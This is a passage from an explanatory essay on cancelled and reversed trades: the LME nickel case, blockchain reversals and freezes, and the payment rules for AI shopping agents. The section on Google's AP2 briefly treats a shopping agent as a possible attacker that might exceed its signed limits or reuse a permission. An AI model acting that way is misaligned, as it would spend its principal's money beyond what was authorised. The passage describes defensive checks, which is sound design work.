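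The legislation does not define an orderly market or an exceptional case. The judges used guidance from IOSCO, an international body of securities regulators, which lists large concentrated positions among the causes of disorder. They also cited a definition from Nasdaq that mentions short sellers rushing to buy. Both descriptions fitted nickel. The judges thought it might be undesirable to define exceptional cases in advance. Leaving them undefined lets an exchange deal with an emergency nobody foresaw, but traders cannot work out beforehand which of their deals are safe, whereas American share traders can look up a percentage that helps them judge.

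### Elliott's objections

Elliott, the investment firm that had sold nickel at the high prices, took its case to the Court of Appeal, but Jane Street did not appeal.

Elliott argued first that the LME had no power to cancel its trades. Elliott relied on RTS 7, a set of technical rules under MiFID II that requires exchanges to be able to cancel trades when their systems malfunction and to publish a cancellation policy. No system had malfunctioned, and the LME had published no policy for an event like this one. The judges held that RTS 7 deals with trading by computer programs, and Elliott had traded in the LME's inter-office market, where traders mostly agree prices by telephone. They also read the cancellation provisions as covering only malfunctions, so RTS 7 did not restrict the wider power in rule 22.1. This second reason would probably cover trades made by programs too, but the appeal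 judges did not have to apply it to such trades, because Jane Street, which had traded electronically, was no longer in the case.

Elliott also complained that the exchange had not asked for its views, while members worried about margin calls had telephoned the chief executive. English law normally gives people a chance to speak before a public body does them serious harm. The Court of Appeal agreed that this principle protected the sellers, and held that the High Court had left the exchange too much freedom to decide whom to consult. An exchange may skip consultation only if it would be impossible, impractical or pointless, and judges must examine any such claim closely.

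The LME passed that test. Elliott had proposed an online meeting for everyone affected, but the judges thought this could have taken most of the day and delayed the decision until the next. Traders would also have been unlikely to discuss their positions or their risk of default in front of competitors. The judges pointed out that the LME had warned in a notice at 8.15 a.m. that it might reverse trades, nearly four hours before it announced the cancellation. Elliott could not name anything it would have said in that time that might have changed the outcome.

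Those four hours were of limited use. The executives made their decision in a meeting that ended at about 9.52, and the notice invited questions only from members. Elliott was not a member. The LME could have added a line asking sellers to email their objections by 9 a.m., with almost no delay. A marketplace for AI agents could collect short statements from every affected party within minutes, although somebody would still have to weigh them.

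The parties also disputed whether the decision was rational. Elliott wanted the LME to let the trades stand and collect margin based on Monday's closing price. UK rules require a clearing house to collect enough margin to cover its likely losses, and leave the estimate to the clearing house as the expert. LME Clear's procedures allowed it to replace a price that did not reflect the current market, and Elliott argued that it should have done so. The judges said there was no current market price to substitute on 8 March. They also accepted the clearing house's concern that it would have held too little collateral if a member had defaulted.

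Elliott argued that the LME had improperly used its power to cancel trades in order to protect members from default at the expense of people who had traded lawfully. The judges thought the LME had acted for the market as a whole, and noted that any cancellation benefits some people and harms others.

Finally, Elliott argued that the LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, had known too little before cancelling the trades. He had not established why nickel had risen or when trading had become disorderly, and he did not know that his own staff had turned off the price bands. A public body must make reasonable inquiries, but English judges intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. The Court of Appeal thought it was enough for Chamberlain to know that the price rise was extreme and had no political or economic explanation. Learning about the short squeeze would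 only have confirmed that the market was disorderly.

This standard suits emergencies, but it is low enough that an exchange can lawfully cancel billions of dollars of trades without knowing that it helped cause the problem.

### Why the sellers received no damages

The Financial Services and Markets Act protects the LME and LME Clear from damages claims over what they do as regulators, except for acts in bad faith and breaches of the Human Rights Act. Elliott did not allege bad faith, so to win damages it had to show that the LME had violated Elliott's right to property. Traders suing American exchanges over such decisions have to prove bad faith.

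The High Court thought that Elliott had no property to lose, because the LME had cancelled its deals before they were fully matched. When two traders agree a price in the inter-office market, a contract of sale exists only after their brokers enter the details and LME Clear matches them. The Court of Appeal, however, was prepared to treat the deals as possessions, because only routine processing remained and nobody could have backed out. On this view, a delay between agreeing a deal and completing it does not by itself leave a trader without rights.

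Elliott still lost, because its right to the money had always depended on the LME not using rule 22.1. The judges compared Elliott's position to an earlier case in which a man lost his home after his wife gave notice on their joint tenancy, as the tenancy agreement allowed. Elliott's deals had likewise proved less valuable than it had hoped. The judges added that even if the cancellation had interfered with Elliott's property, the danger of a chain of defaults would have justified it. They also thought a trader who had considered the rule that morning should have seen a real risk of cancellation.

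The Supreme Court refused Elliott permission to appeal on 29 January 2025, according to the LME's *Judicial review*, a summary of the litigation on its website. Three other groups of claimants, including the investment firms AQR and Winton, then dropped their claims for damages.

Few operators of AI marketplaces could count on the same result. Quoine, the cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, lost because its contract gave it no power to cancel. The LME had that power, as legislation required, and also had a statutory immunity. In return, it has to meet the standards of a public authority, and the Court of Appeal said that traders' agreement to its rules did not lower those standards. A shopping platform could copy rule 22.1 into its terms, but that would not give it the immunity. The judges also relied on LME traders being sophisticated people who could be expected to know the rules. That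 would be much harder to say of someone whose AI agent had accepted a platform's terms for them.

### A lawful cancellation and a £9.2 million fine

In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the LME £9,245,900. It was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK recognised investment exchange. The FCA objected that the LME's systems were inadequate for severe market stress, that it had no proper written procedures for its price bands, and that it had not told the market how the bands worked. None of these breaches concerned the cancellation, but the last two were breaches of RTS 7, the rules Elliott had relied on in court without success.

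To set the fine, the FCA started with 10% of the £146.8 million that the LME had earned from electronic trading in its metal contracts since January 2018. It reduced the result by 10%, mainly because of the LME's reforms, and by a further 30% because the LME settled early. The first reduction might have been larger if the LME had been more forthcoming. LME managers learned on about 9 March 2022 that staff had suspended the price bands, and the FCA asked about the bands on 6 April, but the LME did not disclose the suspension until 19 May. The FCA did not think the LME had meant to mislead it.

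The sellers received nothing from the fine, which was worth about $12 million at the time. Elliott alone had claimed lost profits of $456 million. The penalty was based on the LME's revenue rather than on other people's losses from the cancellation, so it gave the LME only a weak financial reason to avoid cancelling trades again.

In January 2021, consultants reviewing the LME's compliance with MiFID II had warned that its price bands would do little to restrain prices in a volatile market. They recommended a mechanism to halt trading or hold prices back for a short time. The LME responded that the consultants did not know about its wider, static band, but they were unlikely to have known about it because the LME's own manuals and compliance reports barely mentioned it.

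Better controls might have made the cancellation unnecessary, but leaving the price bands on would probably not have been enough. Even with the static band limiting moves to $6,000 an hour, nickel could have reached about $73,000 a tonne by 7 a.m. If margin rises in proportion to price, LME Clear would then have needed roughly $15 billion from its members instead of $19.75 billion. If the night staff had telephoned a manager at 4.49 a.m. and trading had stopped at once, it would have needed about $7 billion. On these rough numbers, the failure to call a manager mattered more than the suspension of the bands.

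### Price limits and position reports

While the nickel market was closed, the LME decided to set daily price limits for all its base metals, with nickel limited to moves of 15% in either direction. If that limit had already been in place when nickel closed at $28,919 on Friday 4 March, the price could not have risen above about $33,300 on Monday and would have taken at least nine trading days to pass $100,000. The LME, the banks and the regulator would have had more than a week to find out who was short and whether they could pay.

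But a short seller who finds no nickel on offer at the $33,300 limit still needs to buy the next morning. If sellers elsewhere want $50,000, the clearing house is also collecting margin based on a price at which nobody can buy. In March 1980, COMEX's daily limit on later silver contracts hid brokers' losses in this way. The LME's limit would help most if managers used the extra time to deal with the large positions driving the price.

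For that, they need to know about positions, including those held outside the exchange, which Oliver Wyman's review for the LME identified as a major cause of the crisis. Members must now report their own and their clients' off-exchange positions every week, a rule that first covered nickel and later all metals. Robin Martin, the LME's head of market development, says in *LME nickel futures* (2024), an article from the futures industry trade association FIA, that the exchange combines these reports with its own records to see positions in close to real time.

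A weekly report is too slow to follow a squeeze that lasts two trading days. It could still have given a warning in 2022, since the press was reporting on large nickel shorts three weeks before the crisis. The FCA has also changed its own rules to address the risks from large private positions.

Other reforms included clearer standards for clearing members and better real-time monitoring. The LME also approved metal from four more suppliers, which could provide up to 100,000 tonnes of nickel for delivery, more than its warehouses held when Russia invaded Ukraine. A short seller who can buy and deliver real metal has less need to buy back futures at any price.

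### What a cancelled sale costs a dealer

These reforms should make another mass cancellation less likely, but a dealer still has to plan for one. Suppose a dealer sells 100 tonnes of nickel on the exchange at $80,000 a tonne during a squeeze, and at the same time buys 100 tonnes elsewhere at $79,000 a tonne as a hedge. If both deals stand, the dealer makes $100,000 whatever happens to the price.

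Now suppose the exchange cancels the sale and the price returns to $48,000. The dealer still owns 100 tonnes bought at $79,000 and loses $31,000 on each, or $3.1 million in total, which equals the profit from 31 successful trades.

If *p* is the probability of cancellation, the dealer's expected profit is

(1 − *p*) × $100,000 − *p* × $3,100,000.

This equals zero when *p* is $100,000 divided by $3,200,000, or about 3.1%. A dealer who thinks cancellation is more likely than that would expect to lose money on average. A cautious dealer would refuse the trade at an even lower probability, because a single $3.1 million loss might ruin the business.

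The dealer could instead charge more. With the same prices, the profit per tonne needed to break even is *p* × $32,000, which is $320 if the chance of cancellation is 1% and $3,200 if it is 10%. Short sellers who have to buy would pay the extra, so fear of cancellation makes a squeeze more expensive for the people cancellation is meant to rescue.

The example assumes that the price is certain to fall after a cancellation and that the dealer cannot sell the hedge sooner. If the price stayed at $80,000, the dealer could sell the hedge there and lose nothing. But exchanges usually cancel trades because they think the price is wrong, so the price is likely to fall when they cancel. Elliott, by contrast, had bought its options cheaply long before the squeeze, so the cancellation mostly cost it a profit.

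The Court of Appeal's view that traders should have seen a real risk of cancellation therefore creates a problem for the market. A dealer who takes that risk seriously will refuse to sell, or ask for a much higher price, just when the market most needs sellers. Trading programs can assess the risk for every order and withdraw immediately. If many AI agents run on the same model and estimate the risk in the same way, they may withdraw together.

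An operator could reduce the problem by promising in advance not to cancel sales below a stated price, which would bring *p* close to zero for those trades. It could also arrange for the buyer to compensate the dealer. In the example, cancellation saves the buyer $3.2 million, which is $100,000 more than the dealer loses. Rule 22.1 does not provide for such a payment. A buyer close to default might not be able to pay immediately, but could perhaps do so after the price had fallen.

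### Who left and who came back

The number of open nickel futures contracts on the LME fell from 236,000 at the end of February 2022 to 126,000 at the end of the year, according to the FIA. The Reuters columnist Home (2022) reported that nickel trading volume in August was 47% lower than a year earlier.

The cancellation may not explain the whole fall in volume, because several other things happened at once. The war made metal prices volatile, and large margin calls had used up traders' cash. The nickel market was closed for a week. After it reopened, the LME did not restore trading in Asian hours until March 2023, so for a year nickel's electronic trading day was more than a third shorter than usual. The shorter day would have reduced volume even if nobody had lost trust in the exchange.

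Nickel trading also fell on the Shanghai Futures Exchange, which suspended it for two days after the LME acted. Shanghai's volume in August 2022 was 74% lower than a year earlier, a steeper fall than London's. The LME's cancellation did not undo any trades in Shanghai, so much of the decline there presumably had other causes. This suggests that the cancellation explains only part of the LME's loss. However, some firms buy in one city and sell in the other, so a firm that leaves London may stop trading in Shanghai too.

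The evidence from individual firms is clearer. Transtrend, a Dutch fund manager, closed all its positions on the LME, saying it had "lost confidence" because of the cancelled trades. The FIA found that hedge funds were especially likely to leave. They do not produce or use metal, so they did not need the LME's contracts to protect a business. Volume in the LME's other metals also fell, although the exchange had kept those markets open. This could reflect lost trust in the exchange as a whole, or just another effect of the war.

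Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the best buying and selling prices, would be a better measure than trading volume because they would show what dealers charge for the risk of cancellation. Volume can be high even while dealers charge more for each trade. The FIA's article gives no figures for spreads.

Nickel trading volume has clearly recovered. Average daily trading rose from 34,840 contracts in the first quarter of 2023 to 60,991 a year later, although the return of Asian trading hours accounts for some of the increase. By the end of March 2024 there were 223,000 open contracts, about 5% fewer than before the crisis. Daily volume averaged 65,094 contracts in 2024 and 85,048 in 2025, according to figures carried by Mondo Visione, a financial news service. The LME's *The Monthly Prompt April 2026* (2026) reports a new quarterly record for nickel at the start of 2026.

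Some of this growth had causes other than renewed trust. The column *LME puts 2022 nickel crisis behind it as trading booms* (2025) credits larger stocks in LME warehouses and investors' renewed interest in metals. In *Resurgent London Metal Exchange rides speculative tsunami* (2026), Home reports that American tariffs disrupted the metal trade and that speculative money flooded in during late 2025. He concludes that most funds seem to have forgiven the LME. He is probably right. Funds can choose other investments, so their return is better evidence of trust than the return of a nickel producer who needs a hedge.

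Producers and manufacturers had few alternatives to the LME. Jim Lennon, an analyst at the bank Macquarie, thinks this is the main reason nickel traders came back. Buyers and sellers want to trade where everyone else does, and the nickel market is too small to support several exchanges. The Shanghai exchange prices its contracts in yuan, and firms outside China find it difficult to trade there. CME, the American exchange group, chose to concentrate on aluminium. In May 2024 Abaxx, a start-up exchange in Singapore, and a London company led by a former LME chief executive were still preparing to compete.

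Shanghai's nickel volume tripled in the first half of 2026 compared with 2025, according to *Shanghai nickel breakout signals new metals trading landscape* (Home, 2026), although an exceptional January accounts for some of the increase. Shanghai does not seem to have taken this business from London, since the LME had its second-busiest quarter ever across all metals from April to June 2026 (LME, 2026).

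An AI marketplace that cancels trades may not recover as well as the LME did. The LME kept most of its users after cancelling $12 billion of nickel trades, partly because they had nowhere else to trade nickel on the same scale. A shopping agent may be able to switch to another platform in seconds, and its owner might never bother to switch back.

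## Blockchains: reversing transactions on systems that promised not to

Blockchains resemble a marketplace for AI agents more closely than the silver, share or nickel markets do. Programs called smart contracts hold the money and carry out many of the trades, the market never closes, and the designers wanted every confirmed transfer to be final. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share. Its validators (miners, on some networks) add new entries, so no single company can edit a balance as Quoine did. But validators can change a balance if enough of them agree, and they have done so several times since 2016.

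### Ethereum and The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, 11,000 investors put in 12.7 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million. Investors could withdraw their share, but the contract sent the ether before it reduced their recorded balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this with a program that requested another withdrawal each time a payment arrived. The contract kept paying because the recorded balance had not yet changed, and the attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million.

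The fund's rules prevented the attacker from moving the ether out until 27 July (cryptonewz, 2016). Ethereum's users spent those weeks arguing about a hard fork, a software change that makes computers running the new version incompatible with those running the old one.

Opponents of the reversal held that "code is law". They argued that investors had agreed to let a program run the fund, and the program had done what its code allowed. If a majority could take ether from one unpopular holder, they said, no other holder could be sure of keeping theirs. Supporters replied that nobody had invested intending to reward someone for exploiting a bug. They also had a practical advantage that the London Metal Exchange lacked, because the stolen ether had not yet passed to anyone innocent.

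The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, declined to choose whether to fork. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could make the decision. In an informal poll that weighted votes by coins, 87% favoured the fork, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*.

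The fork took effect on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, including ether that friendly hackers had taken out of the fund to protect it, into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. As the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* specifies, the new software transferred ether from a list of accounts. It left the old entries in the ledger, so everybody else's transactions since June stood. Fortune's (2016) description of the fork as a full rollback is therefore misleading.

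Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners moved to the new version at once. Some of the others kept the old version running, and on their ledger the attacker still owned the ether. That network became Ethereum Classic, and anyone who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both networks. The dissenters could keep using a ledger on which the reversal had never happened, whereas traders who dislike a cancellation on an ordinary exchange can only sue or leave.

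That protection would be weaker now, because many tokens on Ethereum stand for something outside it, such as a dollar in a bank. A fork copies the token but not the dollar, so the company holding the dollars would have to pick one version of the chain, and most users would probably follow the company's choice.

### Sui freezes first and votes afterwards

In May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators froze $162 million of it before the thief could exchange it, according to Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. They did this by refusing to process transactions from the thief's addresses. Returning the money was harder because it required a transfer that the thief had not signed.

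Cetus asked for a vote on changing the software to allow a reversal. Each validator's vote was weighted by its stake, the coins that holders had assigned to it, and holders who disagreed with a validator could move their coins to another. If neither side had won by 3 June, the software would have stayed as it was. According to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed early. The foundation abstained, but it, Cetus and the security firm OtterSec share control of the wallet that received the money, as CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports.

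Sui resolved its case in a week, compared with nearly five weeks for The DAO, and its network did not split. Freezing first helped, because validators can lift a mistaken freeze. They could reasonably act within hours and leave the irreversible step to a vote. Ethereum had a similar pause only because The DAO's code happened to include one.

This speed worries people who want transactions to be final. Validators who can agree within hours to ignore a thief's address could also agree to ignore the address of a political party or a business rival. Sui's coin holders had no say until the freeze was in place.

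### JELLY: a price chosen by validators

Hyperliquid is an exchange with its own blockchain. It specialises in perpetual futures, which follow the price of a coin and never expire. When a trader's collateral runs low, the exchange sells the position. If nobody buys it, a vault funded by other users takes it over.

On 26 March 2025 the vault took over a short position of 392 million JELLY, a little-traded coin, from a trader who had allegedly manipulated the price. Every rise in JELLY's price now cost the vault money. While the vault held the position, Binance, a much larger rival, listed JELLY and the coin's price jumped. At one point the vault was down $13.5 million, according to cryptonewz's *HyperLiquid Delists JELLY After Vault Squeezed in $13M Tussle* (2025).

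That day Hyperliquid's validators voted to delist the contract. They closed every position at $0.0095, the price at which the trader had opened the short, and the vault finished with a profit of $703,000, according to FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short-squeeze, delists token* (2025). Hyperliquid later calculated refunds using a closing price of $0.037555, almost four times as high. Someone who had bought a million JELLY contracts at $0.02 would have made $17,555 at the refund price but lost $10,500 at the validators' price.

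The exchange's foundation promised to refund these buyers the difference, except for addresses it had flagged as suspicious, according to The Defiant. The buyers did better than the nickel sellers, because an organisation with an interest in the exchange's survival compensated them for their losses from the validators' decision, which protected the vault.

The decision still angered critics, including Gracy Chen, who ran the competing exchange Bitget and said it "sets a dangerous precedent", as AMBCrypto reported. Chen had an interest in criticizing a rival, but her objection had merit. Hyperliquid's validators used repricing, which the LME had rejected as unfair, and chose a price that rescued their own exchange's vault. Hyperliquid's token fell by about 28% over the following days.

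Hyperliquid then moved delisting votes onto the blockchain, where a delisting happens automatically and publicly once validators with enough stake vote for it. The foundation planned to use four of its own validators for the first demonstration, according to CryptoRank (2025). The new procedure makes the decision easier to see but does little to make the people deciding independent of the exchange's interests.

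Hyperliquid kept most of its business. By January 2026 it was taking in roughly $600 million a year, although some users still complained that it had too few validators (Fortune, 2026).

### A rule for taking money from the winners

A futures exchange pays the winners with the losers' collateral, which can run out. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and buys futures on 100 coins at $100 each. The exchange tries to sell when the price nears $91, but the market is falling so fast that the next price is $88. The trader has lost $1,200, which is $200 more than the collateral.

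An ordinary clearing house would take the $200 from its default fund, and might also ask its members for money. Crypto exchanges often don't know who their traders are, and they could withdraw their money within minutes of hearing that they might have to contribute. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) explains that exchanges therefore rely on a fixed rule that assigns the losses immediately.

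Under auto-deleveraging, the exchange closes a winning trader's position against the bankrupt trader's. According to Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging*, this happens at the previous mark price, the exchange's last estimate of fair value. If that was $90.50, the buyer loses only $950, which the collateral covers. The winner, who had bet on a fall, gives up $2.50 per coin compared with the current price, or $250 in total, which is $50 more than the exchange needed. The winner also loses any profit from a further fall.

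Hyperliquid chooses the winners by a published score:

(mark price ÷ entry price) × (position size ÷ account value).

Suppose a coin has risen to $100 and some short sellers cannot pay. One profitable trader bought at $50 and holds $10,000 of futures in a $10,000 account, for a score of 2 × 1 = 2. Another bought at $80 and holds $50,000 of futures, also in a $10,000 account, for a score of 1.25 × 5 = 6.25. The exchange closes the second trader's position first, despite the smaller gain per coin, because that trader used more leverage. Users with no open positions bear none of the loss.

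The biggest test came on Friday 10 October 2025, after the American stock exchanges had closed for the weekend. News about US tariffs set off what *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) calls a record cascade of forced sales. Between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC, Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions, with about 16 rounds of auto-deleveraging. An hour-long committee meeting like the one over nickel would have been too slow to intervene.

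### Did a published rule avoid complaint?

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes a history of complaints about closed positions. Traders with large profits and relatively little leverage often had their positions closed, and some threatened to sue.

Hedged traders have particular reason to object to auto-deleveraging. It can close the futures that protect a dealer against a further fall in the price of its coins, much as the 2010 share cancellations could undo one of two trades that hedged each other.

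Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winners on 10 October than it needed to cover the shortfall. In a replay of the day by Chitra and colleagues, the best alternative rule cut the excess to about $3 million. One of the simplest alternatives takes the same percentage of every winner's profit. The replay assumes that a different rule would not have changed prices or what traders did, and critics had already questioned how the first paper measured the amount needed. Chitra also works for Gauntlet, a company that models risk for crypto platforms. Still, a rule designed for a single emergency probably took too much when the exchange applied it repeatedly.

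By the end of November, Hyperliquid had lost nearly half of its open interest, the total value of contracts still outstanding, while Binance and another competitor had recovered. Many traders blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive rule, but Chitra's analysis suggests that Binance overused auto-deleveraging far more. If so, the amount of overuse cannot explain why Hyperliquid lost more business. Perhaps traders reacted more strongly to Hyperliquid because its records are public and Binance's are not.

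The October complaints were more useful than those over JELLY, because outsiders could test them against the data and propose something better. Over JELLY, people had objected that validators with a stake in the outcome picked a price that suited them. In October they mostly objected to a formula and how heavily the exchange had used it. A trader could also have calculated the score beforehand and borrowed less. No formula will satisfy everyone, because Chitra proves that none can always keep the exchange solvent while also treating traders fairly and protecting the exchange's future revenue.

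Rules fixed in advance also have a weakness, as the JELLY incident showed. Hyperliquid's vault acquired the JELLY short because it took over failing positions automatically. An operator that relied only on published rules would have had to let the vault keep losing money.

### Dollars with an off switch

Several payment protocols for AI agents use stablecoins, which are tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The issuer's smart contract can hold a list of blocked addresses and reject any transfer to or from them, so the issuer can freeze tokens without a vote by validators. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that the two largest coins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation.

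In the US, the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires licensed stablecoin issuers to be technically able to seize, freeze or destroy their coins, or block transfers of them, and to do so when they receive a lawful order. The order must identify the coins or accounts, and its target must be able to challenge it. These requirements take effect by January 2027. The Act is much clearer about obeying orders than about helping a company that has just been robbed and has no order yet. In such cases, issuers rely mostly on their own terms of use.

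Until recently Circle generally waited for a court order before freezing funds, and by then the money had often gone. Tether froze funds more freely but inconsistently. Both acted quickly on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, most of it in around 20 minutes, and Binance and the US government asked them for help. The analytics firm TRM Labs, as cited in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), timed Tether's first freeze at 37 minutes after the main theft and Circle's at 40. Tether says it took 30 minutes. Tether eventually froze more than $1.5 billion and Circle froze $1.1 billion.

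The thief kept about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer that could freeze them. *Binance's $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) reports that some of this came from a hurried exchange of $325 million in USDT for ether worth about $285 million. The thief accepted a loss of more than 12% to hold an asset nobody could freeze. Honest users might also pay a little extra for that protection, especially since freezes can affect them too. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that not all of the frozen wallets belonged to the hackers. An AI agent selling goods could unknowingly receive stolen coins and have its balance frozen after sending the goods.

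These were freezes rather than reversals, and the money did not go straight back to Binance. In November the FBI said it had seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen funds (Associated Press, *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance*, 2026). The US government also went to court over the $1.1 billion in USDC, and *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) explains why recovering it is complicated.

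### Who gets the frozen money?

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, also intervened. About four hours after the theft began, its Security Council, a small group with emergency powers, temporarily changed the network's software to move some of the stolen assets to an address the thief did not control, then restored the original version. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) values the recovered assets at $30 million.

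Only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can release the assets. Binance asked for one on 5 November and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). It also promised to cover, without limit, any legal losses of the council members and Arbitrum's developers. By 2 December the proposal had passed the minimum of 150 million votes in favour, but a delay of at least 18 days had to follow the vote. An Abu Dhabi court had also issued an injunction in November, as CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports.

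The council had done much the same in April 2026, when it froze 30,766 ether, then worth roughly $70 million, after another theft. Aave Labs and four other crypto organisations proposed using the ether to compensate the victims. But Gerstein (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a lawyer for people with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea, served Arbitrum with a notice restraining it from moving the ether. These creditors had been waiting for payment since at least 2015, and presumably argued that the ether belonged to North Korea because its hackers had stolen it. The organisations had to rewrite their proposal to comply with a court order.

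Once a network has moved its users' money, creditors, governments and rival victims can be expected to ask for it to happen again. A court gains nothing by asking this of a network that cannot move the money. This is a stronger argument for "code is law" than the one opponents of the 2016 fork made. Arbitrum froze the ether within days of the April theft, then needed weeks of votes and legal work to decide who should have it. Still, the victims of both thefts were better off with a claim on frozen money than with none, and few of them would have chosen a network on which the thief kept everything.

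## The rules under which AI agents buy and pay today

Some AI agents already pay for data and online services by themselves, and others shop on ordinary retail sites. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have written several sets of rules for these purchases. Most of the controls apply before payment, and the rules help much less once an agent has paid for the wrong thing.

International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, counted more than 160 million payments by agents on its blockchain, Base, in June 2026, or about 60 a second. The figure doesn't measure the value of the payments, and many may be tiny because an agent can pay for a single piece of data. Coinbase also has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. In retail purchases, a person often still completes the transaction. Buyers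 in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for instance, check out with a payment method they have saved.

### Amazon tries to keep agents out

The first way a marketplace can control an agent is to refuse it entry. Amazon has tried this with Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser, which includes an assistant that can shop for the user.

On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Perplexity's assistant, Comet, out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it, according to Amazon's complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity also declined to add a label to Comet's requests that would have identified the assistant to Amazon. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of "covertly" intruding into the store, and Amazon sued in November.

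Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused it before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction.

The decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the shopper's computer. When the shopper asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Only the shopper's browser contacts Amazon. The Act punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that this person would be the shopper, because the assistant is a tool. They also worried about exposing ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

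Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Amazon's bid to block Perplexity is narrow. The result might differ for an agent whose developer's servers contact the shop directly, and Amazon may still enforce its terms of use as a contract. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

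Amazon then turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day, also accusing it of misleading the appeals court. The case is continuing even though Amazon lost the injunction.

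Amazon may do better with a contract claim. LinkedIn had trouble using the same hacking law against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon's position is more awkward because its agreements are mainly with the shoppers. It could close their accounts, but it would then lose their business.

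Amazon's motives are also mixed. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, which are reasonable security concerns. Meta answers that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. An operator that shut out a rival's agent during an emergency would face the same suspicion as the silver exchanges' governors in 1980.

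The block on Muse did halt one company's agents, although faulty purchases don't seem to have prompted it. There seems to be no well-known case of an operator cancelling completed purchases because AI agents made them. Shops and banks probably already refund some purchases made by agents, but refund records may not show whether a person or an agent chose the goods.

### Google's protocol: limits that the buyer signs

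Once an agent is inside a shop, the payment rules apply. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed on the assumption that the shopping agent itself may be an attacker. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, therefore has other parties check the agent's work at several points.

Suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy a printer cartridge while she is away. The agent drafts two mandates, which are permissions for her to sign. The Checkout Mandate covers what it may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. She reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not rely on a language model, and signs them. The mandates might limit the agent to certain shops and products, a maximum price and a deadline.

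When the agent finds a cartridge, the shop sends back a signed description of the order. The agent signs a final version of both mandates for that exact order. It then needs approval from three parties:

1. The credential provider, which holds the manager's card details, compares the payment with her limits. It releases a payment credential only if they match. The card network may check too.
2. The shop compares the order with the limits on what the agent may buy.
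3. The shop's payment processor makes sure that the credential belongs to this order.

Each of them can refuse. A shop or bank may use a language model to talk to the agent, but conventional code has to do the checking, so the agent can't get past a price limit by arguing.

The manager has fewer options after signing. AP2 recommends that permissions expire as soon as the task allows, but the main specification has no step for withdrawing one early. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a competing design from a banking standards body, objected that under AP2's previous version an approved agent could spend any amount and a compromised agent would keep running until somebody noticed. The signed limits now restrict the amount, but to stop a compromised agent, the manager would probably have to ask her bank to block the card.

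AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse a permission after a successful purchase. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the least trusted party in AP2. A shop cannot see whether the agent has used the same permission elsewhere. The credential provider can more easily catch a second use because it sees the payments to every shop.

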